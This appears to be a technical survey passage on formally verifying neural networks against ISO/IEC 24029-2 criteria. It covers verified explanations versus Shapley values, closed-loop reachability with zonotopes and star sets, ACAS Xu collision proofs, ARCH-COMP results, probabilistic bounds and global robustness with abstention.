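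The largest network in this group of studies has about 230,000 ReLUs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, found that the standard search took four hours per digit on this network and kept 452 of the 784 pixels in the explanation. The verifier timed out on every one of those pixels without finding a counterexample, and the search keeps a pixel after a timeout just as it would after a counterexample.

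Their remedy is to sort pixels into three groups: those the verifier proves can safely vary, those with a counterexample, and those it cannot decide. Later queries also let the unknown pixels vary, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. Averaged over only three images, the new search took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels fixed, of which 207 had counterexamples and 249 were unknown. A counterexample may rely on changes to unknown pixels, so it does not prove that the pixel being tested has to stay fixed.

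De Palma and colleagues also save time by reusing work. The queries in such a search differ only in which features are fixed (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026), so a verifier can start from the case splits of the previous query, and an attack can start from the input that came closest to changing the label. On networks with 100 hidden units, their program was up to 16 times as fast as earlier search strategies.

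### The conflict with Shapley values

An attribution can contradict logical relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* includes a function of four binary features that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 0 if exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 differs from its value in (0, 0, 1), and 1 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the function outputs 1 because none of them differs.

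Changing x2, x3 or x4 alone turns the output to 0, so all three are necessary. With those three fixed, the output is 1 for either value of x1, so x1 is irrelevant. Yet x1 has a Shapley value of −0.172 and the others have 0.120 each, so ranking the features by absolute value puts the only irrelevant one first.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 such functions of four features at each of the 16 possible inputs. They computed exact Shapley values with all inputs equally likely:

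| Problem at one or more inputs | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value | 65,320 | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero | 7,800 | 11.9% |

The share of functions overstates how often the problem affects a single prediction. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, or 10 percent. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables that nobody would train a model to reproduce. Decision trees trained on six public data sets, with 6 to 10 features each, are better evidence. Depending on the data set, the order was wrong for 3 to 59 percent of inputs, and for three data sets it was wrong for more than half. None of these models is a neural network with continuous inputs, so the rates may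 not carry over to such networks.

Approximating Shapley values adds a separate error. The widely used tool SHAP estimates these values, and its estimates ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

One reply is that the two notions measure different things. In the four-feature example, the output averages 13/16 over all inputs but only 5/8 over those with x1 = 0, and the Shapley value correctly reflects this drop. But x1 is still logically irrelevant, because it cannot help to change this particular prediction.

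Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider and reject this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, arguing that an irrelevant feature should have no importance. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in some minimal adversarial example, which is a set of changes that alters the label but no longer does so if any one change is dropped. Shapley values are therefore a poor guide to what could overturn a decision. The proof does not refute them as a measure of average effect, and the standard's phrase "impact on the output" could mean either average effect or the ability to change the decision.

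Another reply is to keep the Shapley formula but change the value function v(S), which assigns a number to each set of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the faults to the usual value function, which is an average output. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes an alternative that assigns 1 to each input with the same label as x0 and 0 to every other input, then averages these values. This resolves only some of the faults. In the four-feature example, the output is already 1 exactly when the label is unchanged, so the scores stay the same.

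*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets the stricter condition that a score must be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Defining v(S) as 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it is not satisfies this condition. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no score is negative. A feature's score is positive only if adding it makes some insufficient set sufficient. The enlarged set then contains a minimal explanation that includes the feature, so the feature is relevant. Conversely, removing a relevant feature from a minimal explanation leaves an insufficient set, and adding it back makes the set sufficient again, so its score is positive. In the four-feature example, x1 now scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each.

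### What this gives a relevance criterion

According to ISO/IEC, a relevance criterion requires a demonstrated link between each input and the outputs, over a domain. A minimal explanation from a complete verifier provides much of this. The verifier gives a counterexample for each fixed feature and one proof that covers all the free features together. The domain is explicit because the query must specify x0 and ε. However, the clause also calls for a method that separates the influence of each input, which a minimal explanation only partly provides. In the example network, the counterexample (0.6, 0.4) changes both inputs, and neither change alone would produce a counterexample.

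The standard's example of recognising a vehicle by its wheels becomes two robustness queries, with no attribution method or baseline to choose:

- **Hold the wheel pixels fixed and free the rest.** A proof means that the wheels are enough to guarantee the label on D.
- **Hold the rest fixed and free the wheel pixels.** A counterexample means that every sufficient explanation includes at least one wheel pixel.

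The second query is needed because, if D is small enough, the label is constant throughout D and any set of pixels passes the first query. If D is very large, the first query may be too strict, since the free pixels could depict another object. A good network can also fail the first query when D is moderate in size. Wu and colleagues found that explanations for digits included black background pixels, because white strokes there would turn one digit into another. A developer who expects every important pixel to lie on the object would wrongly reject such a network.

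A minimal explanation does not provide the ordering that defines relevance in the standard. Sorting features into necessary, relevant and irrelevant gives at most three ranks. For a finer order, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes listing all minimal explanations and scoring each feature by how often it appears in them, with more weight for smaller explanations. The number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Shapley values based on sufficiency also give an order, but computing them directly takes a verification query for every set of features.

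The correspondence with clause 5.5 is therefore loose, because an engineer has to choose a scoring rule before there is an order to check. Even then, the order may not show whether the network meets a developer's requirement. In the example network with a radius of 0.4, a developer might require x1 to come first, but both rules give x1 and x2 equal scores.

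## Reachability in one network pass and in a closed loop

"Reachability" has two meanings in this field. In much verification research, it means finding the outputs that a network can produce in a single pass. In ISO/IEC 24029-2, it concerns whether an agent that repeatedly uses the network to act on its environment can get into certain states. A tool that offers "reachability analysis" may therefore be unable to check the standard's reachability criterion. For example, PyRAT stands for Python Reachability Assessment Tool, but Lemesle and colleagues use "reachability analysis" to mean computing the set of outputs reachable in one pass.

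### Reachability in a single pass

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, gave the single-pass problem a general form, building on earlier work on output ranges. They choose a function o that turns the network's outputs into one number, then look for the lowest and highest values of o(f(x)) over a region of inputs. The choice of o determines which property the result describes. When the inputs of the example network move by up to 0.2 around (1, 0), two choices give:

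| Function o | Range on the region | What the range settles |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1.6 to 2.4 | Sensitivity: the output variation is 0.8 |
| Score B minus score A | −1.8 to −0.2 | Stability: B never catches up, so the label is always A |

Ruan and colleagues call the width of the range the "reachability diameter", which is the same quantity as the output variation. They also prove that the label is constant exactly when no other class ever scores higher than the original one, if ties count as success. Single-pass reachability therefore corresponds exactly to the sensitivity criterion in clause 5.4 and to the stability criterion for classifiers in clause 5.3, once the engineer has decided how to treat ties. It does not correspond to clause 5.6, although that clause is called "Reachability".

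The tool DeepGO finds the range by sampling points and using a Lipschitz constant K to limit how far the function can fall between them. Suppose x2 stays at 0, x1 varies from 0.8 to 1.2, and K is known only to be at most 3. Score A is 1.6 at one end and 2.4 at the other, so between them it cannot fall below (1.6 + 2.4)/2 − 3·0.4/2 = 1.4. Sampling the point where the score could be that low, x1 = 0.867, raises the bound to 1.57, close to the true minimum of 1.6. The method doesn't use details of the layers, so it also works for networks that are not piecewise linear.

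DeepGO can estimate K from the slopes between its samples and increase the estimate by a safety factor. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does not affect convergence, but their argument holds only as the number of samples becomes very large. If a run stops early with an estimated K, its result is not proven, because the samples can miss the steepest part of the function, as they can in CLEVER.

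### The network in a loop

In ISO/IEC's clause 5.6, the network controls an agent. At each step, the network receives the current state s and computes an action f(s), and the environment responds with a new state:

s′ = g(s, f(s))

The function g is the environment model that the clause requires. To complete the question, an engineer needs a set of initial states, a set of failure or goal states, and a time horizon T, which is the number of steps to check. Let R_t be the set of all states that the agent can be in after t steps. Two requirements are then possible:

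- **Avoid:** none of the sets R_0 to R_T contains a failure state.
- **Reach:** every trajectory from the initial set enters the goal set within T steps.

Researchers call this reach-avoid verification. Goubault and Putot's university lecture *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks* lists such closed-loop properties separately from robustness and from requirements on a single network pass.

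A loop with one state variable is enough to compare the two meanings of reachability. The controller is f(s) = −ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), the environment is s′ = s + 0.5·f(s), and the agent starts anywhere in [0.8, 1.2]. The first term gives −s when s is positive and the second gives −s when s is negative, so f(s) = −s and each step halves the state. The agent is in [0.4, 0.6] after one step and in [0.2, 0.3] after two. If states below −0.1 are failures, the agent never reaches one, because halving keeps the state positive.

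For failure states in a deterministic environment, the reachability property in ISO/IEC 24029-2 corresponds exactly to the avoid requirement with no time limit. The property concerns whether the agent can reach the failure states, with no horizon mentioned, and the avoid requirement is that it cannot. A proof for a finite horizon is weaker because the agent could still reach a failure state later.

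Reachability is defined as whether it is *possible* to reach a set of states, but clause 5.6.1 also describes goal states that the agent "shall reach". Suppose the goal is [0.2, 0.25]. An agent that starts at 0.9 is at 0.225 after two steps, so reaching the goal is possible. An agent that starts at 1.1 goes from 0.275 to 0.1375 without entering the goal, so not every trajectory reaches it. The correspondence for goal states is therefore loose until the engineer specifies whether one trajectory or all of them must reach the goal.

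An invariant can prove safety for an unlimited number of steps. An invariant is a set that contains all the initial states and no failure states, and that the system cannot leave once it is inside. In the example, [0, 1.2] is an invariant because halving any number in it gives another number in it. Checking this takes only one query about the combined function s + 0.5·f(s). Single-pass tools can therefore help prove a closed-loop property if the function they analyse includes the environment.

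### How errors grow from step to step

For the same loop, interval arithmetic raises a false alarm after two steps. With s in [0.8, 1.2], the controller's output f(s) lies in [−1.2, −0.8], so 0.5·f(s) lies in [−0.6, −0.4]. Adding this interval to the one for s gives [0.2, 0.8]. Repeating the calculation from there gives [−0.2, 0.7], which contains states below −0.1.

| Step | True states | Layer-by-layer intervals |
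|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.15 | −0.55 to 0.8 |

The network analysis introduces no error, since [−1.2, −0.8] is the exact range of the controller's output. A complete verifier for single passes would return the same interval. The error comes from the addition, which treats s and f(s) as independent. To reach 0.2 after one step, s would have to be 0.8 while the controller responded to a state of 1.2.

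The error also compounds, because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set. The true width halves at every step, while the computed width grows by 50%. After ten steps, the true width is 0.0004 and the computed width is 23.

Splitting the initial set reduces the error but does not stop its growth. Splitting it in half is enough to remove the false alarm at step 2. Proving safety takes 115 pieces for 10 steps and about 6,650 for 20 steps. The problem is worse with several initial state variables, since the engineer may have to split each of them.

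### Sets that keep the link

The remedy is to describe the state and the controller's output with the same variables. A **zonotope** does this with noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The initial state is s = 1 + 0.2e, where e is one such number. All states are positive, so the controller's output is −1 − 0.2e, and the next state is

1 + 0.2e + 0.5·(−1 − 0.2e) = 0.5 + 0.1e

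This gives [0.4, 0.6], and the next step gives 0.25 + 0.05e, or [0.2, 0.3]. These sets are exact because e appears in both terms and partly cancels.

A zonotope can't represent a ReLU exactly when its input x can be either positive or negative, because the ReLU's graph bends at zero. For x between l < 0 and u > 0, Goubault and Putot enclose the graph between the parallel lines λx and λx − λl, where λ = u/(u − l), and add a noise symbol to cover the gap between them. Starting from [−0.1, 0.3], the loop's true next set is [−0.05, 0.15]. Zonotopes with this rule give about [−0.09, 0.19], and plain intervals give [−0.25, 0.35]. The zonotope error is much smaller, but every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds some error at every step.

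A **star set** adds linear constraints on the shared variables. In the notation of *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), it contains all points x = Vα + c for which Cα ≤ d. The constraints allow ReLU to be handled exactly. For example, the start [−0.1, 0.3] can be written as s = 0.1 + 0.2e and split into one part with e ≥ −0.5, where s is not negative, and another with e ≤ −0.5. The controller is linear on each part, so the two parts together give exactly [−0.05, 0.15]. However, every undecided unit can double the number of parts. Linear environments cause no further loss of precision because a linear map of a star set is another star set.

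A **Taylor model** is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. It suits environments with nonlinear dynamics. For example, when s is between −0.2 and 0.2, sin(s) is s plus an error between −0.0014 and 0.0014, so the polynomial captures most of the dependence on s. Some tools instead use polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets because they allow products and powers of the noise symbols.

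### Why low sensitivity does not imply safety

A controller that always outputs 0.2 has an output variation of zero on every domain, so it satisfies the strictest stability criterion and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. In the same environment, s′ = s + 0.5·f(s), the controller raises the state by 0.1 at every step. If states above 2 are failures, an agent that starts at 1.2 fails after nine steps.

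In the other direction, a sensitive controller can be safe. Let the controller be f(s) = −k·s, and require every state to be within 0.1 of zero after ten steps:

| k | Output variation on [0.8, 1.2] | Largest distance from zero after ten steps | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Fails |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.001 | Passes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | Passes |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Fails |
| 5 | 2.0 | 69 | Fails |

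No upper limit on sensitivity separates the controllers that pass from those that fail, because the least sensitive controller fails by doing nothing and the most sensitive one fails by overcorrecting further at every step. Control engineers use "stability" in a third sense, for a loop whose state stays near a resting point or returns to it. The loop with k = 1 is stable in this sense even though its controller's output varies. The controller with constant output is stable in ISO/IEC's sense, but its loop drifts away from the resting point.

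The draft of Part 3 describes reachability as something that can be seen as "a variation of the stability or sensitivity properties", with the agent in a loop. This is partly true. The state after T steps is a function of the initial state, so an engineer can treat the whole unrolled loop as one function and check where its outputs lie. For regression, the stability formula with fixed limits, l ≤ output ≤ u, expresses the same kind of check. An avoid requirement whose failure set is everything outside those limits is that formula applied to the state at every step.

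The other formulas do not fit. A sensitivity threshold limits how far apart the final states are, but not where they are. With the constant controller, the states after nine steps fill [1.7, 2.1], which is no wider than the initial set but lies partly in the failure region. The draft defines stability as an invariant output, which does not rule out failure either, since a final state of 2.1 for every start would satisfy it.

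Sensitivity can still help with a proof if the engineer adds an exact trajectory and the environment model. The controller with k = 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so one step of the loop multiplies the distance between two states by at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The trajectory from s = 1 passes through 0.5 and 0.25. All other trajectories start within 0.2 of it, so they are within 0.3 of it after one step and 0.45 after two. This gives [0.2, 0.8] and [−0.2, 0.7], the same loose sets as interval arithmetic, because both methods ignore that the action opposes the state.

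A more important difference, which ISO/IEC identify in the same passage of the draft, is that stability and sensitivity tests treat inputs as independent, while reachability tests use a coherent sequence of inputs. The network's actions determine its next inputs, so a controller can do well on a data set and then steer the agent into states that the data set does not cover.

### The same network in different environments

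A reachability result depends on both the network and its environment. Suppose a disturbance can add any amount between −w and w to the example's state at each step. If w is 0.05, the state never falls to −0.1, however long the loop runs. If w is 0.1 and the network is the same, the state can be as low as −0.1375 after four steps, which is a failure.

Such a disturbance is bounded but has no assigned probabilities. Clause 5.6 mentions only environments that evolve deterministically or stochastically, and an environment with this kind of disturbance fits neither description well. Reach-avoid verification handles it by requiring safety for every disturbance within the bounds.

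Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found this dependence in ISO/IEC's example application. They used neural network verifiers to bound the advice the networks could give, then computed every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. Relaxing those limits could lead to unsafe encounters. They also showed that changes to the controller, such as lowering the penalty for issuing an alert, could restore the guarantee.

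### Collision avoidance in a closed loop

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of advice, and researchers then compressed an early version by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and chooses one of five commands: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. These networks became a standard test for verifiers that analyze a single network pass. Such verifiers check, for example, that a network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. Bak and Tran point out that meeting such requirements does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other, because the advice can change every second and the outcome depends on how the aircraft moves.

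They set out to prove the absence of collisions under generous assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each command immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A failure is a near mid-air collision, with less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. Their method works backwards:

1. Divide all failure states into small sets, and round every state to a grid before it enters the network.
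2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given command.
3. Run the networks on the grid cells in that earlier set, and keep only the cells where they give that command.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

In the one-variable example, failures are states below −0.1. A state that fails must have been below −0.2 one step earlier, below −0.4 the step before that, and so on. None of these sets overlaps [0.8, 1.2], so the agent is safe at every horizon.

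Because of the rounding, the method only has to run the networks, not analyse their layers, so it works for any type of network. However, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Bak and Tran replay each counterexample on the original networks without rounding, so a confirmed counterexample is a real failure. A proof is weaker because it covers only the system with rounding, and would apply to a deployed system only if that system rounded its inputs in the same way.

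For the full range of speeds, with 1,267,200 sets of failure states, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the collision confirmed the failure. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks steered it back.

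The method produced a safety proof when the aircraft's own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search again found a collision on the original networks, at 964.1 feet per second. The proved range covers less than a fifth of the speeds the system is meant to handle, and all of its speeds (1,100 to 1,320 kilometres an hour) are above those at which airliners cruise. The method also checks for collisions only once per second, although Bak and Tran describe how to extend it to continuous time.

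Simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations:

| | Same altitude | Vertical distance closing |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a collision found backwards | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

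These figures support the warning in the draft of Part 3 that statistical tests can miss sequences that lead to the states in question. The draft recommends statistical methods only when the output space has few enough dimensions and the tests include enough sequences. Although this system has only five possible commands, testing 150 million encounters per situation did not come close to the highest speeds at which it fails.

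### Results for neural control systems in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying systems that evolve over time, has a category for loops with a neural network controller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its eighth round, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. They call it complementary to the competition for single-pass queries. The table shows seven tasks for the three tools that attempted the most:

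| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the one ahead brakes | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
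| Quadrotor reaches an altitude and holds it | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Airplane stays within limits | Disproved, 7 s | Disproved, 6 s | Disproved, 2 s |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | Unknown | No result listed | Unknown |

The tools combine the set representations described above. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the environment. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the linear bounds from CROWN, the single-pass method. The tools still often need to split the initial set. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor and 640 for the robot with ordinary training, but only 25 for the robot with robust training.

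The two robot controllers show how sensitivity affects verification time. The robust one was trained by updating the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. Both controllers meet the same safety requirement, but CORA proved this about 180 times faster for the robust one, probably because the computed sets grew less from step to step.

CORA failed on the docking task because the sets it computed grew too large. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of initial velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. Balancing a pole on a cart is also hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors accumulate over many steps. CORA proved that task only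 after each side of the initial set was cut to 40 percent of its length.

Two tasks show again how much the environment model matters. In VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance benchmark, nine networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can comply with several different accelerations. The tools that attempted it fixed one acceleration at each step. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried both the middle choice and the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder:

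| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 | Proved | Disproved |
| −25.5 | Disproved | Disproved |
| −28.5 | Disproved | Disproved |

The original requirement covers all the choices the pilot could make, so each "disproved" result shows that it fails. The "proved" results don't show that it holds, even in the last column, because the choice that looks worst in one step may lead to better advice in the next.

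The second task is to swing a pendulum into a given range of angles. Three tools proved that the controller succeeds when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously, and it found a failure under that assumption. Clause 5.6 requires an environment model but does not mention timing, although a reader can reasonably expect the model to include it.

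The range of solved tasks has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and 12 inputs, while single-pass verifiers can prove some robustness queries on an image network with 138 million parameters. Closed-loop proofs are therefore practical for small controllers and short horizons, but remain difficult for systems that act many times per second or start from a wide range of states.

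### Stochastic environments

If the environment is random, asking whether a failure is possible can be uninformative, because a gust strong enough to cause one, for example, may always be possible, however unlikely. For such environments, ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows the criterion to express the probability of reaching a set of states. Clause 5.6 does not mention a threshold for this probability, so the engineer has to supply one before the criterion can be true or false.

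Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper bound on the probability of failure. They replace the continuous loop with a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells.
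2. Use a neural network verifier to list the set A(c) of all actions that the controller might choose somewhere in cell c.
3. Assign probability 1 to every cell that overlaps a failure state, and compute the other cells' probabilities from the worst case.

For the third step, suppose an action has several possible outcomes, where outcome i has probability p_i and can lead from c into any of the cells C_i. The bound for cell c is

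P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ p_i · max over c′ in C_i of P(c′)

The first maximum selects the worst action that the verifier could not exclude, and the second selects the worst cell that each outcome can touch. Both choices can only raise the result, so it remains an upper bound.

A corridor with four positions shows how much the first assumption can matter. Position 0 is a failure, position 3 is the goal, and the agent stops at either. At positions 1 and 2, the controller moves towards the goal. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent slips one position the other way. The failure probabilities P1 and P2 satisfy

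P1 = 0.1 + 0.9·P2 and P2 = 0.1·P1

which gives P1 = 0.11 and P2 = 0.011. Now suppose that the verifier cannot rule out a move towards the failure at position 2. The second equation becomes P2 = 0.9·P1, and the bound for position 1 rises to 0.53. With a permitted failure probability of 0.2, the exact calculation proves the criterion and the looser one is inconclusive, although the controller is the same. A purely deterministic analysis would report only that failure is reachable from both positions.

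Katz and colleagues reduce this error by splitting cells in which more than one action is possible. Their program can first run the network at a cell's corners, and if these give different actions, it can split the cell without calling the verifier. They applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance networks loosely inspired by ACAS X and obtained meaningful bounds.

An upper bound suits failure states. For goal states, the engineer needs a lower bound on the probability of success, so both maxima become minima, and only cells that lie entirely inside the goal get probability 1.

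A system can have a low probability of failure even when a proof shows that it can fail. According to Bak and Tran, developers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened, as when ACAS Xu's networks turned the aircraft back towards the intruder. An engineer accepts some such cases under the probabilistic criterion but none under the deterministic one.

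The calculation by Katz and colleagues is a form of model checking, in which a program determines whether a model of a system satisfies a formal requirement. ISO/IEC list model checking among the applicable methods but define it as a "formal expression of a theory", which describes a model rather than a way of checking one. The 2022 draft used the same words to define "model" and had no entry for model checking, so an editor probably changed the term and left the definition in place. The term is better read in its ordinary sense, as in Clause 6.1, where it refers to a technique that can show whether a recurrent network meets its specification.

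## Properties that verification research defines and the standard does not

The defined terms and clause 5 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 do not define monotonicity, individual fairness, equivalence of two networks or probabilistic robustness, and they mention global robustness without a formula. They also do not explain what an input-output property is, although ISO/IEC says one advantage of a reachability criterion is that it can express safety properties that "go beyond input-output properties". The rest of the standard may cover some of these. For example, the draft of Part 3 refers readers to clause 7.4 of Part 2 for the effects of a change of arithmetic at deployment.

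### Why nearby inputs cannot always share a label

In clause 5.1, "global" refers to the size of the region D, which contains all possible inputs. In research, global robustness usually means a comparison of two inputs. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the general definition:

class(x) = class(y) for all x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε

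The nearest term in the standard is stability, but a stability criterion on the whole domain would require the same label everywhere. On a convex domain, the formula is just as strong, even though it compares only neighbours. If input a gets label A and input b gets a different label B, the straight line from a to b can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The label must change between two consecutive points, which are at most ε apart. Every classifier that uses two or more labels on the domain therefore violates the formula, for every ε above zero.

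Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* from the fact that inputs with different labels come arbitrarily close together at the decision boundary. The argument with steps does not need continuity, so it also works on finite domains that contain the steps. For example, any 8-bit image can be turned into any other of the same size by repeatedly changing one colour channel of one pixel by one level. A classifier that assigns more than one label to these images must therefore give different labels to some pair that differ by a single level. In a domain of real photographs, the gaps between classes may be wider than ε, in which case the formula can hold, but the engineer would have to describe the domain precisely enough to exclude everything in the gaps.

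### Three repairs

**An abstain class.** Leino and colleagues let the network decline to answer. Two inputs at most ε apart may then get the same label, or at least one of them must get no label. To build such a network, they use Lipschitz bounds. Let j be the predicted class, y_i the score of class i, and K_i a Lipschitz bound for that score. The network abstains unless y_j exceeds

max over i ≠ j of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·r

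This is the highest score that any other class could reach, relative to y_j, after an input change of size r. So if the network gives an input a label, the original network gives the same label to every input within distance r. The network is therefore globally robust at ε = 2r. If two inputs at most 2r apart both get a label, their midpoint is within r of each, so the original network gives the midpoint both labels, which must be the same.

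In the example network, the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4 when distance is the largest change in any single input value. With r = 0.1, the network outputs A if x1 − x2 is above 0.7, outputs B if it is below 0.3, and abstains otherwise. Two inputs within 0.2 of each other differ in x1 − x2 by at most 0.4, so the network cannot output A for one and B for the other.

A network that always abstains also satisfies the property, so satisfying it means little without an accuracy figure. Leino and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63 percent on handwritten digits for changes of Euclidean length 1.58.

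Athavale and colleagues instead set a **confidence threshold** τ and require agreement only around inputs that the network classifies with confidence above τ, whatever the neighbour's confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) consider this too strict. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, they propose a symmetric form, in which two neighbours must agree only if both have confidence above τ. They reason that a user could send low-confidence predictions to a person for review.

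The symmetric form is the abstain definition applied to a network that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less. With τ = 0.6, the example network satisfies the original form for ε up to about 0.10 and the symmetric form up to about 0.20.

A badly calibrated network can satisfy either form of confidence-based robustness trivially. Dividing both scores of the example network by 100 changes no label but keeps every confidence on the unit square below 0.51. No input's confidence then exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so both forms hold for any ε. A report of confidence-based robustness should therefore include the share of realistic inputs whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

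**A tolerance on scores.** The third repair replaces equal labels with similar outputs:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ for all x and y in D with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε

This property is the small-step reading of the sensitivity criterion, and a Lipschitz constant of at most δ/ε proves it. The repair suits regression better than classification, because inputs with similar scores can still get different labels. For example, the inputs (1, 0.45) and (1, 0.55) get different labels, although neither score differs by more than 0.2.

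The 2026 paper tests both confidence-based forms with a new tool, TwoSafe. Here are some of the results, with a limit of two hours per query:

| Network | ε | τ | Original form | Symmetric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.8 | No answer | Proved, 58 s |
| Particle classifier, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | No answer | Proved, 6,914 s |
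| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity recogniser, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1 s | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity recogniser, 500 ReLUs | 0.01 | 0.9 | No answer | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity recogniser, 500 ReLUs | 0.01 | 0.6 | No answer | Counterexample, 11 s |

The last row settles more than it shows. The original form implies the symmetric form, so a counterexample to the symmetric form refutes both.

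Earlier experiments had covered at most 15 ReLUs, so this is a large advance, but the guarantees are modest. The activity recogniser takes 561 sensor values, each scaled to between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.001 is 0.05% of that range. For ACAS Xu, the domain covers only a small part of the input space, because three of the five inputs vary over intervals no wider than 0.08.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

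A program that decides when to abstain can contain errors. The certifier that Leino and colleagues published had the fault described in the section on Lipschitz bounds, and it approved thousands of digits that an attack could change. Tobler and colleagues found a second bug in the code. If all of a network's scores were equal, it certified the output at every distance, although a tie is the least robust result possible.

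Their replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier works in two stages:

1. It computes a Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of scores. To bound the norm of a weight matrix M, it repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM and takes the square root of the sum of squared entries. Unlike power iteration, this approaches the true norm from above, so stopping early is safe.
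2. For each output, it checks that the winning score leads every other score by more than the bound times the distance e.

The specification states that if the program certifies an output, every input within Euclidean distance e of an input that produced that output gets the same label. The program's first stage runs once per network, and its second stage takes about 8 milliseconds per output.

| Images | Distance | Accuracy | Certified, right or wrong | Certified accuracy | Time for first stage |
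|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| Small colour photographs | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

For digits, attacks changed the label of enough images to show that at most 97.46 percent could be robust, so the certified share could rise by at most 1.72 points. If the digits network abstains whenever the certifier fails to certify an input, it is globally robust at 0.6 by the midpoint argument.

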